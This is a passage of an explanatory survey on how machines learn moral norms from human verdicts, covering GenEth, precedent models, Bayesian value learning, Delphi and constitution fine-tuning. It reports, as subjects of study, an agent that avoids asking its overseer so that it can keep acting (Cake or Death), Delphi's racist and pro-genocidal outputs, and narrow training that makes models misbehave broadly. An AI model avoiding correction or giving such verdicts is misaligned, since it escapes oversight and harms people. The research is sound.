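Unlike a search for weights, GenEth can't handle contradictory verdicts, because it looks for a principle that fits every verdict. Suppose a second patient refuses the vitamin tablet and all the scores are the same as before, but this time the ethicist wants the robot to notify the doctor. GenEth would then need a principle that both accepts and excludes the same pair of numbers.

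The same problem would arise with two different cases if an ethicist wanted the doctor notified about the vitamin but not about the heart medicine. Each clause sets only minimums, so any clause that lets the robot notify for the smaller harm also lets it notify for the larger one.

When two cases have the same scores but different verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to resolve it. If both verdicts are right, the Andersons argue, the cases must differ in some morally relevant way that the scores do not yet show. Perhaps the second patient is confused, and the description needs a new feature. Or perhaps going without the vitamin is more dangerous for this patient, and the scale for harm needs another step. In the driving domain, the case with the bale of hay led to a wider scale for both harm and collisions. If the cases do not differ in any such way, the ethicist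 must reject one of the verdicts.

This is a good use of a contradiction, since it can expose a fact that nobody had thought to include. But two patients always differ in some way, so an ethicist determined to keep both verdicts will find a difference. As with freely chosen weights, the safeguard is that the new feature has to give sensible results in other cases too. Where ethicists really disagree, the Andersons think that machines should not make the decision. That keeps disputed verdicts out of the training data, but it also leaves out many of the dilemmas for which people would most like guidance.

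### Revising rules one case at a time

GenEth accepts cases one by one, but after each new case it starts again from the most general principle and relearns from the whole set. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) instead uses ILED, a learning tool that revises the existing rules. It applies this to a customer service chatbot, for which a trainer types in requests and replies and marks each reply as ethical or unethical.

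In their example, the trainer first enters a reply that advertises a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight, and marks it as unethical. From this one case, the program learns the rule that every reply is unethical. The next reply is supported by evidence and is acceptable, so the program narrows the rule to replies without supporting evidence. Later the trainer marks as unethical a reply that plays on the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, but accepts one that plays on emotions without spreading a false belief. The program then adds a rule against spreading false beliefs, but none against emotional appeals.

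The rules stay readable throughout, and the chatbot does not have to relearn them from scratch whenever a company finds a new way of misleading its customers. But its first rule would have stopped it from saying anything. An agent that starts from the most general rule can behave very strangely until it has seen a few cases, so it should learn from those cases before anyone relies on it. Dyoub and colleagues tested the method only on a small set of examples and left real conversations for later.

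### Precedent as a source of rankings

The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) contrasts reasoning from principles with reasoning from cases and calls for hybrids of the two. GenEth is a hybrid that learns a principle from cases and then applies the principle instead of the cases. In common law, decided cases keep their authority, so a judge has to respect them but can depart from them if the new case differs in a way that matters.

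Horty's *reason model* of precedent makes this exact. A case contains facts that favour one side and facts that favour the other. The court decides for one side and states its reason, which is one or more of the facts in that side's favour. The decision ranks this reason above all the facts on the losing side taken together. The reason therefore also outranks any smaller selection of those facts, and it still outranks them when more facts favouring the winning side are added to it. A later court may decide either way, as long as its decision does not make one set of facts rank both above and below another.

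The bridge robot of Baum and colleagues also turns a correction into a ranking, but it ranks individual rules. The reason model ranks sets of facts, so it can represent two modest reasons together outweighing a strong one without assigning a number to any of them. However, it assumes that an additional fact never weakens the side it supports, so it fails on the example of heat and rain, as simple addition does. The Andersons' clauses have the same limitation, because a higher score on a duty can never count against an action.

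In 2022 Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed precedent as a way for machines to acquire norms. Alcaraz and colleagues cite their paper for the complaint that it is unclear which norms an agent has learned when it is trained purely by machine learning. Canavotto's 2023 talk on this approach, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, describes a body of norms whose growth is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". The authority does not have to foresee cases, because each decision adds a few rankings when a case comes up. Several people can contribute to the same body of norms, since each only has to avoid contradicting the others' earlier decisions.

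### Two precedents for a robot childminder

Canavotto suggests a robot childminder as a possible application. In a made-up case, a child asks to stay up and watch a film, and the robot can allow it or refuse. It would favour allowing the film if there is no school tomorrow, a friend is visiting, or the child has finished their homework. It would count against the film if it is late or the child has a cold. Each parent has decided one case.

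| Who decided | Facts for | Facts against | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | No school tomorrow | Late | Allow | No school tomorrow |
| Father | No school tomorrow, friend visiting | Cold | Refuse | Cold |

The mother's decision ranks "no school tomorrow" above "late". The father's ranks "cold" above "no school tomorrow" and "friend visiting" together, and therefore above each of them separately.

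One evening it is late, the child has a cold, and there is no school tomorrow. The only reason to allow the film is that there is no school. Allowing it would rank that reason above the late hour and the cold together, and so above the cold alone. That would contradict the father's decision, so the robot has to refuse, although neither parent has ever judged this combination.

Now suppose the child has also finished their homework. The father's decision did not involve homework, so no precedent ranks the cold above finished homework. Allowing the film because the homework is done would not contradict any precedent, and neither would refusing it because of the cold. The precedents still limit the reasons that can be given. Nobody can refuse just because it is late, since the mother has already ranked "no school tomorrow" above the late hour.

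If the robot asks the mother and she allows the film, the breadth of her reason affects which other cases her decision settles. If she gives the finished homework as her only reason, her decision ranks it above the late hour and the cold together, so the robot must also let a child with a cold stay up late on a school night, provided the homework is done. She may not have meant that. If she gives the homework and the free day tomorrow as a joint reason, her decision doesn't settle the school-night case. People who correct a robot in passing will often give the shortest reason that comes to mind, and in this model the shortest reason has the widest consequences.

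### Cases nobody has decided

The parents' five facts allow 21 combinations with at least one fact on each side. The two precedents settle 10 of them. If each fact counts as one point for the action it favours, GenEth's method would derive a broader principle from the same verdicts. An action is preferable if the cold counts in its favour, or if neither the cold nor the free day tomorrow counts against it. This principle settles 18 combinations and produces a tie in the other three.

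The two methods agree on all 10 combinations that the precedents settle. They differ on the eight combinations in which the child has a cold and has finished their homework. The principle requires the robot to refuse in these cases, because it generalizes the father's decision about one evening into a rule that a cold always takes priority. The precedents leave these eight to the parents.

The principle may well be right. The father may think a child with a cold belongs in bed whatever else is true, and then a robot that keeps asking about homework is a nuisance. A principle is also useful when nobody is available to answer. A car has no time to consult anyone about a pedestrian, and a reasonable guess from similar cases is better than no answer. But the principle doesn't distinguish the authority's verdicts from guesses, and a guess can be as poor as the tie between the pedestrian and the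 lane.

With precedents, the robot can at least tell when past decisions don't settle a case. The reason model determines only which decisions are allowed, so how the robot should act in such a case is a separate design decision. It could ask, follow a cautious default or pick an option at random. It should probably not record its own choice as a precedent, because a guess made one evening would then bind the parents on later evenings.

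The number of open cases also grows quickly with the number of facts. Any new fact that favours the side that lost earlier can reopen the question, so with fifty relevant facts instead of five, an old decision will seldom settle a new case. Lawyers have many past decisions to draw on, but a family does not. Existing norms can provide more material. According to the Vienna research funder WWTF, a project led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis aims to translate large collections of norms, such as road traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

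Precedents are also difficult to use when the authority changes their mind. If the father decides that a cold is no reason to miss a film when a friend is visiting, his new decision contradicts his old one, which the basic model doesn't allow. Courts deal with this by overruling earlier decisions, and a childminder would need some equivalent. In GenEth, the ethicist can delete the old case and let the program find a new principle, though this may unintentionally change the answers to other cases.

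A designer could also combine the two methods. The robot would act on the learned principle when the precedents require the same answer, and ask for a verdict when they leave the choice open and there is time to ask. Given the parents' two decisions, it would act without asking in 10 of the 21 combinations. In the other 11, it could propose the principle's answer, where there is one, and let a parent confirm or correct it.

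## Learning from verdicts that come without reasons

A parent who corrects a robot childminder may say only "no, not tonight". The reason model of precedent can't use that answer, because it needs a stated reason to work out which facts outrank which. The algorithm of Alcaraz and colleagues learns from verdicts without reasons, but only after somebody has drawn a graph of the relevant facts. Other designs need less such preparation. Some start from a list of possible moral views and estimate which one the authority holds. Others train a neural network on so many verdicts that nobody has to list the relevant facts.

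### The authority's view as a hidden fact

Abel and colleagues assume that there is one correct *utility function*, which gives a numerical score for how good each action is in each situation, and that the agent can't observe it. They treat this function as part of the hidden state of the world, which makes the agent's problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The agent assigns a probability to each candidate function and updates these probabilities when people answer its questions. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected score, including the benefit of what it will learn along the way.

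The first test is Cake or Death, a toy problem by Stuart Armstrong. An agent considers two hypotheses equally likely: that baking cakes for people is ethical, or that killing people is. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion, who always answers truthfully, which is ethical. Baking the cake scores 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people scores 3 if killing is ethical, and doing the wrong thing scores 0.

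Baking at once is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, and killing at once is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking first and then doing the right thing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

Armstrong had shown, however, that a similar agent can prefer not to know. Suppose the agent's goal is the average of the candidate functions, weighted by their current probabilities, so that the goal changes as the agent learns. A cake is worth 0.5 by its present goal, and the killing is worth 1.5. If the agent asks, it is equally likely to end up baking or killing, so asking is worth only 1 by the present goal, and the agent kills without asking. In the version of Abel and colleagues, the goal stays fixed and only the agent's beliefs about it change, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

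The example is less reassuring when asking is difficult. If asking a question lowers the score by more than 0.5, the agent kills three people while believing there is only a 50% chance that this is right, because killing scores 3 on one hypothesis and 0 on the other. If a wrongful killing scored −100, the agent would never kill without asking. It would ask if the penalty for a question were below 1.5, and bake if it were higher. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and they have to be comparable across moral views that differ on almost everything.

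### When a question is worth its cost

An agent of this kind revises its beliefs with Bayes' rule. If *H* is a hypothesis about the authority's view and *v* is a verdict, then

P(*H* | *v*) = P(*v* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*v* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*v* | not *H*) P(not *H*)]

Here P(*H*) is the agent's belief before the verdict, and P(*v* | *H*) is how likely the verdict would be if the hypothesis were true.

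In a constructed example, the bridge robot faces the hard case, with one person drowning and another in the way. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the authority ranks rescue above not pushing, and a 30% chance of the reverse. The right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The robot can radio the authority, whose answer reflects their real view nine times out of ten.

If the robot goes at once, the expected value is 7. If it asks and the answer is "go", its belief that rescue comes first rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. If the answer is "wait", that belief falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. The robot therefore follows either answer and is right nine times out of ten, for an expected value of 9 before any loss from delay. Asking thus adds up to 2. If each step of delay reduces the value by 0.5 because the swimmer is tiring, the robot should ask only if it expects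 an answer in less than four steps.

| Belief that rescue comes first | Value of acting at once | Value of asking, before its cost | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 70% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 85% | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

In the last row, even the answer "wait" would leave the robot 68% confident that rescue comes first, so it would go anyway. Asking therefore has no value, even if it had no drawbacks. Not asking is reasonable if the 95% is well founded, but if the designer simply set it too high, the robot will be wrong and won't ask.

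In Abel and colleagues' second problem, Burning Room, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and it doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The short route goes through the fire, while the long route avoids it but gives the object time to burn. When there is a fire, the long route has a value of 5.7. The short route has a value of 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if the owner prefers the robot. Asking a question lowers the value by 0.5.

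They conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but this doesn't follow from their figures at even odds. Asking is then worth (6.5 + 5.7) / 2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route. Asking is better than taking either route only if the robot is between about 63% and 97% sure that the owner prefers the object. The figures also seem to rest on different assumptions. The −11 fits a robot that burns up before it can deliver the object, while the 6.5 fits one that delivers the object even when the robot burns up. If the object is lost with the robot in both cases, the short route is worth −0.5 to an owner who prefers the object, so the long route is always better and the robot has no reason to ask.

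These slips don't undermine the general method, but they show how much its recommendations depend on numbers the designer has to supply. A safety property that Abel and colleagues claim for the method also depends on these numbers. They argue that an agent that weighs the downsides of gathering information would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to learn whether such experiments are unethical. That holds if the agent already thinks the experiments are probably very bad, but the agent in Cake or Death, which starts with even odds on whether killing is right, has no such protection.

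The agent also can't learn a view that is missing from its list of hypotheses. If the authority wants the robot to cross only when the person on the bridge can swim, neither of the two hypotheses is right, and further verdicts will move the robot back and forth between them. A longer list helps, but exact solutions quickly become infeasible as problems grow. Abel and colleagues name better approximations as an open problem.

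### What sample-size guarantees prove

How many verdicts are enough? Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, apply a standard result from learning theory. Suppose the agent chooses from a finite set of |*H*| candidate rules and picks one that fits every verdict it has seen. To be confident at level 1 − δ that this rule errs in at most a fraction ε of cases, it needs

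*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

judged cases. The proof is short. A rule that errs more often than ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^*m* of getting all *m* cases right by luck, and this is less than e^(−ε*m*). With |*H*| candidates, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the formula.

An authority can rank ten moral rules in 3,628,800 different strict orders. The number of cases required to learn the authority's order grows with the natural logarithm of that figure, which is only about 15. To be 99% confident of erring on at most 5% of new cases, the agent needs the authority's verdicts on 395 cases.

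The result depends on ruling out most conceivable moralities beforehand. An agent might instead describe cases by 20 yes-or-no facts and consider every possible way of assigning "permitted" or "forbidden" to the 1,048,576 combinations. By the formula, it would then need about 14.5 million cases, far more than there are combinations. Shaw and colleagues make the same point with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats another on average over all possible rules. An agent can therefore generalize only if someone has made assumptions about what the right rule looks like.

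For a model with a fixed number of adjustable weights, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. With 50 weights and 100 possible values for each, the formula gives about 2,350 cases for an error rate of at most 10% with 99% confidence. Alcaraz and colleagues reached roughly that accuracy with 200 cases. The formula is for the worst case, and Shaw and colleagues say that far fewer may be enough in practice.

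The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, that the verdicts are correct, and that future cases come from the same source as the training cases. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. The guarantee doesn't cover a care robot that trained on verdicts from a quiet ward and then moves to an emergency department. Even where the assumption holds, the formula treats all errors as equally serious. If the hard case on the bridge makes up 1% of the robot's journeys, a robot that always gets it wrong but gets every other case right has an error rate of 1%.

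Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of moral behaviour is possible only relative to a particular ethical framework, and that finding a suitable model and enough samples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand. They also argue that we should hold machines to the standard we set for people, who don't have to prove that they will never do wrong.

### Verdicts in ordinary language

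Every design so far needs somebody to describe a case with a fixed set of *labels*, the morally relevant facts that a case description marks as present or absent. A neural network that takes ordinary sentences as input doesn't need these labels.

Marcello Guarini tried a small version of this in 2006, with a network that learned to classify described actions as permissible or not. According to Abel and colleagues, the network could learn different moral rules for two people if one appeared in the training cases more often than the other.

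Delphi, released in 2021 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, did the same thing on a far larger scale. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. A user types a phrase, and Delphi returns a short verdict. It labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong.

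The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gives a fuller account of the data. The judgements came from four existing datasets, one of which supplied about 1.5 million of them. The researchers created additional examples by rewording statements, for instance changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and pairing the new statement with a "no". There were therefore fewer than 1.7 million separate human verdicts. The people who gave them were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

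Crowdworkers judged a sample of 1,000 of Delphi's answers on situations held out of the training data and rated 92.8% of them correct. GPT-3, a general language model of the time, scored 60.2%. The 2021 paper takes this as evidence that such models lack moral sense and need explicit teaching. But GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included some solved examples, which closes about two thirds of the gap, so much of its trouble was evidently with the task and the expected form of the answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 79% without examples. The published comparison includes no later models, and both of these are now well behind the best ones.

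Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the training data and 93.2% when trained on all of it, so a thousand times as many verdicts added only about six percentage points. The underlying language model seems to have already contained most of the necessary knowledge, such as what bears and children are and why people object to killing.

Delphi also coped fairly well with added detail. The researchers wrote 259 situations that vary a simple action by adding context. When the context changed, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, but they matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time. Its training also helped with related tasks. After 100 further examples for each task, it predicted judgements based on particular ethical theories better than comparable models did.

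### How Delphi failed

Delphi's public demonstration attracted more than four million queries, and many exposed problems. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also found it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* gives another odd pair of verdicts, that becoming a robot was bad but becoming a cyborg was acceptable. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that Delphi struggled with potentially unlawful acts. Being in a hurry, for instance, should never excuse running a red light.

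Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi more systematically by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences like "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences. The errors were concentrated on certain groups, with a rate of about 6% for those defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. Adding "should" to the sentences cut the overall rate to 0.2%, which suggests that Delphi had partly confused the rights people ought to have with those they have in practice. Delphi also misjudged some customs. For example, it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

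An accuracy of 92.8% is compatible with all of this, because the test cases came from the same collection as the training cases. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi's method requires training situations that represent all situations in which someone might want a moral judgement, and they see no way of telling what such a sample would look like. Visitors to the demo asked whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, a question rarely asked by users of Reddit, the website whose posts are the source of much of the Norm Bank.

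Talat and colleagues also found that the verdicts mix several kinds of judgement. Delphi's output was "you shouldn't" for both drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first verdict presumably concerns health and the second a religious rule. Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was labelled "bad", though it is unwise rather than immoral. A correction that included a reason would separate these cases. An agent that sees only the verdicts has to guess that "bad" means several things, and it may apply a lesson about allergies to a question about honesty.

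### Repairing a network with data and with rules

Nobody could directly edit Delphi's judgements about homeless people, so the researchers corrected them with more verdicts. They selected about 78,000 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three people check each answer. They then retrained the model, now called Delphi+, on the enlarged data, which included some 200,000 new question-and-answer pairs. This reduced its errors on the human rights sentences from 1.3% to 0.7%. In the system of Dyoub and colleagues, by contrast, a single judged reply can be enough to change a rule.

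Jiang and colleagues' second repair restored hand-written rules. Their hybrid system takes an event such as "mass genocide for greater good", generates paraphrases of it, and splits it into parts, here "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi gives a verdict on each of these. A separate program applies rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It uses another language model to predict what the event would probably involve.

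The system now has a collection of verdicts, some of which contradict each other. It tries to keep as many as possible while avoiding contradictions. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases count three times as much as verdicts on the parts or from the rules. The majority of the verdicts it keeps determines the answer. In the genocide example, "achieve a greater good" gets a positive verdict on its own, but the other verdicts outweigh it and the final answer is negative.

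The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi alone on a set of difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, but 2 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank cases. The gain is modest, and the system now depends on someone's choice of ten principles and three weights. It may be more useful that a person can now see which verdicts went into an answer and adjust a rule that misfired, although each of Delphi's own verdicts is as opaque as before.

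### Training current language models on moral answers

Delphi was a model built specifically for moral questions. Developers now usually train general-purpose language models on examples of good answers and hope that what the models learn extends to requests the examples don't cover. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how far it extends.

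They started with Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without any concern for safety. More than 90% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They then wrote four short "constitutions" (lists of principles). Three followed ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which puts duties and prohibitions first; and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. The fourth described an agent that is subordinate to humans and leaves all ultimate goals to them.

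For each constitution, a larger language model read harmful requests, such as one for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and rewrote the first model's answers to fit the principles. The researchers trained the small model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The 500 harmful requests covered many kinds of harm in the "broad" versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" ones. The researchers removed every harassment request that also involved weapons, and every illegal one that also involved misinformation, so they could test the models on kinds of harm missing from training.

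All the narrow models became much safer in general. Even the worst gave unsafe responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. So a model trained only to refuse help with harassment will also refuse many other kinds of requests.

How much carried over depended on the constitution. With broad training, the virtue model was the safest, and the consequentialist and deontological models were about equal. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was clearly the safest. After the illegal-acts training, which left out misinformation, the consequentialist model did worse on misinformation than the other two, although all three had been equally good on that topic with broad training. A developer who compares moral approaches only on familiar requests could therefore pick one that does worse on unfamiliar ones.

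Del Pinal and colleagues also asked whether the models had picked up a particular ethical outlook or just a general habit of being good. They presented 360 statements, such as that one should follow moral rules regardless of the consequences, and asked whether each model would say such things. They scored each model from 2 to 8 by how strongly it favoured its own theory compared with the other theories and with the other models.

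| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The consequentialist and deontological results are the most interesting because training moved these models in opposite directions. The high score for virtue ethics means less, since the original model already agreed with most virtue ethics statements. The scores are based only on rankings among four models, so small differences in score don't matter much.

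It is surprising that learning to refuse to help with harassment should make a model more utilitarian. All four constitutions presumably call for a refusal there, so the difference must have come from the wording of the answers, including the explanations in them. If so, the experiment is partly evidence for the value of giving reasons, since the models seem to have learned from the reasons as well as the refusals.

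The study has other limits as a test of learning from an authority. A language model wrote the training answers, so no person judged the cases. Agreeing with a statement about rules is different from following rules when it matters. The models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Why a few hundred examples go so far

The study of ethical personas reverses a finding from 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. *Nature* published a version of that work in 2026. Del Pinal and colleagues explain both results with the "persona selection model", which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out in February 2026. According to this account, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and later training mostly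 selects and refines one of them. A few hundred answers can change a great deal because they only have to indicate which character to play.

If this is right, a view that is common in books and on the internet should carry over well to new cases, because the model already has a character that fits it. An unusual view may carry over less well. Suppose a hospital panel has worked out a careful position on when to override a patient's refusal, and few people have written anything like it. The model might reproduce the panel's verdicts on the training cases but treat new patients as a more familiar kind of doctor would. Del Pinal and colleagues raise the general worry that even an ideal ethical theory could perform badly far from its training examples if the model has no robust idea of someone who holds it.

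They also warn against taking each topic's training answers from whichever ethical theory gives the best ones. A model trained on virtue-ethics answers about cybercrime and deontological answers about misinformation might do well on both topics, but nobody could predict how it would handle bullying. Verdicts from a group of people with different outlooks could produce a similar mixture.

### Broad coverage and its price

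The main advantage of learning without labels is that nobody has to prepare a label for each new fact. Dargasz's robot can't learn to treat strong swimmers differently, but a language model can read that the person on the bridge is a strong swimmer, and it has probably learned enough about swimming to infer why this matters.

However, a network that can use any fact may rely on an irrelevant one. Suppose a robot learns from camera pictures of 200 judged situations. By coincidence, the authority approved a rescue in every daytime picture and judged that the robot should wait in every night-time one. The network might learn to attempt rescues only when it is light. It would get all 200 cases right and do well on new cases collected in the same way, but it would fail to rescue someone who fell into the water at night. An agent with labels can't make this mistake unless a designer included a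 label for daylight. An agent that received reasons would also avoid it, since the reason "a person is drowning" rules out the daylight explanation after one case.

The mistake is also hard to find and correct. In the other designs, a person can look up the clause, ranking or weight behind a decision. A neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, none of which stands for the importance of rescue. A person can ask a language model to explain its verdict, but the explanation is more text from the same network and may not describe what produced the verdict. Shaw and colleagues suggest extracting logical statements from a trained network and checking whether they contradict each other. They haven't built such a checker, and one that only looks for contradictions would miss the daylight rule because that rule is consistent.

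A better test is to change one fact at a time. If the robot's verdict changes when only the light does, something is wrong, and the tester can tell without inspecting the network. But the tester has to think of changing the light, which partly undoes the network's advantage that nobody had to list the facts in advance.

A designer could also have a language model read the situation and fill in the labels, then use explicit rules or weights to produce the verdict. The authority could then correct a misreading and a bad priority separately. This would bring back a readable moral parameter, but it would also bring back the list of labels, which might leave out the strong swimmer because nobody thought to include it.

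## What a judgement tells the agent about the authority's view

An agent has to infer the authority's moral view from verdicts alone. Most of the designs so far treat each verdict as a correct report of that view. But tiredness or a bad camera angle can also affect a verdict, and sometimes the authority gives none.

### When the authority stays silent

The moral judge in Baum and colleagues' design responds only to violations. Formally, it is a *partial function*, meaning that it has an output for only some of its inputs. The advisor in Jahn and colleagues' newer design works the same way, and in both designs the robot changes nothing when it gets no response.

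Correcting the agent only when it errs saves the authority a lot of work, but it makes learning depend on luck. Suppose the bridge robot has a rule for rescuing and a rule for waiting, but no ranking between them, so it picks one at random whenever they conflict. The authority thinks that rescue comes first, so each time there is a 50% chance that the robot goes to the rescue and hears nothing. The chance that it gets no correction in *n* encounters is therefore (1/2)^*n*, or about 3% for five encounters. The robot learns nothing from these rescues, and it keeps picking at random until it leaves somebody in the water and the authority corrects it.

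These figures are for an authority who notices every violation. If the authority notices only a share *q* of violations, the chance of no correction rises to (1 − *q*/2)^*n*.

| Share of violations noticed | No correction in 5 encounters | No correction in 10 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 24% | 6% |
| 10% | 77% | 60% |

If the authority notices one violation in ten, a robot that gets the hard case wrong half the time will probably still have no recorded violations after ten encounters with that case.

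A robot that works with probabilities could learn from silence, but it would need an estimate of how often the authority notices violations. For example, the robot might start with a 50% probability that waiting in the hard case is wrong, then wait and hear nothing. If the authority notices 80% of violations, the silence lowers that probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If they notice only 10%, it falls to 47%. Further silences add evidence only if the authority's lapses are independent. If a pillar blocks the camera's view of the bridge, a hundred crossings without an objection provide no more evidence than one.

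Even when the authority is paying attention, its silence can mean either that the robot did what was required or that it picked one of two permitted actions. A robot that has tried both actions without hearing an objection could conclude that both are permitted, but the algorithm of Baum and colleagues does not record silent encounters. A simple improvement would be to give the authority two extra buttons, one for "that was fine" and one for "I wasn't watching". The verdicts that Alcaraz and colleagues use avoid the ambiguity because they list every permissible option, but the authority then has to provide a full list for every case.

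### A wrong rule or a badly executed action

When the authority does object, the agent has to work out what to change. Suppose the robot already ranks rescue first and sets off towards the swimmer, but takes a detour. The authority sees it turn away and says it should have gone to the rescue. The robot's priorities were right, so it should change how it steers.

This can't happen in the setup of Baum and colleagues, because the judge and the robot share one list of the steps that count as part of a rescue. In Dargasz's thesis, the robot learns how to rescue by practice, but the judge in one example accepts only one step as the start of a prompt rescue. The two could therefore disagree when the robot is already on its way. After a correction, the robot ranks the rule behind the correction above every rule it was following. If it was already following the rescue rule, the procedure, read literally,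 would rank that rule above itself, which makes no sense. The software may catch this, but nothing in the feedback indicates that the route was the problem.

Jahn and colleagues handle blame better because their agent has separate parts. The moral part holds the *reason theory* (the agent's rules and their priority order) and uses it to list the permitted kinds of action. Another part chooses a concrete action, and a guard should block anything not on the list. When the advisor objects, the moral part can look up the list it issued. Either the list was wrong, or the guard let through an action that wasn't on it. The moral part then sends the criticism to whichever part was responsible.

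In their example, a therapy assistant protected a patient's location instead of reporting the risk of self-harm. The patient's message contained no request, so the rule about following wishes did not apply, and protecting the location was the only entry on the list. Because reporting was missing from the list, the fault lies in the reason theory when the advisor objects. The moral part finds no rule that links foreseeable harm to reporting, so it adds one and ranks it above every rule that applied in this conversation, in this case only the privacy rule.

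Later, the patient sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The assistant has no ranking between following wishes and reporting harm, so both are on the list and it may do either. Suppose it follows the wish and the advisor objects again. The execution was fine, because the action taken was on the list, and the fault is the missing ranking. In the first conversation, Jahn and colleagues' moral part rules out a fault in the other parts because reporting was missing from the list. Here reporting was on the list, so that test alone would give the wrong answer. The moral part must also check whether the action taken was on the list, and the two checks together have four possible results.

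| Was the action taken on the list? | Was the demanded action on the list? | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Missing rule or wrong priority | The assistant protects the location and does nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Missing priority | The assistant respects the wish not to intervene |
| No | Yes | Execution | The assistant tries to report the risk but calls a wrong number |
| No | No | Both | The assistant may only protect the location, but posts it online |

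### When the authority and the agent see different facts

This comparison can't detect a failure of perception. Suppose the assistant has learned to report foreseeable harm, but a patient hints at a harmful plan so indirectly that the assistant misses it. The assistant then doesn't apply the rule, so reporting is missing from the list and the error is attributed to the reason theory. The rule already exists, so the moral part can only raise its priority. If the patient had also asked the assistant to keep the conversation private, reporting would now outrank patients' wishes in every later conversation, and the assistant would still miss hints.

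Jahn and colleagues mention in a footnote that the advisor usually can't observe the whole situation and may see different things from the agent, but they leave this out of their model for clarity. Baum and colleagues give their judge exactly the facts in the robot's own description, so the judge and the robot always work from the same facts. A human judge's information will often differ from the agent's. An overseer may have read in a patient's file about an earlier crisis that the assistant has no record of, or a judge on the shore may not see that the swimmer has a lifebelt. The verdict can then be right for the situation the authority had in mind but wrong for the one the agent recorded.

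When a correction includes a reason, the agent can check whether it had recorded the fact cited. If it hadn't, it can ask about that fact before changing any rule. An agent that hears only "that was wrong" can't do this. The check can reveal what the agent missed, but it wouldn't reveal that the authority missed the lifebelt, because the authority has no reason to mention something they didn't see. To catch such cases, the agent would have to show the authority its own description of the situation first.

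### How steady people's judgements are

Even an authority who sees all the facts may give different answers on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this by repeating moral questions to the same people in ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the facts so that participants would be less likely to recognize the repeated pairs.

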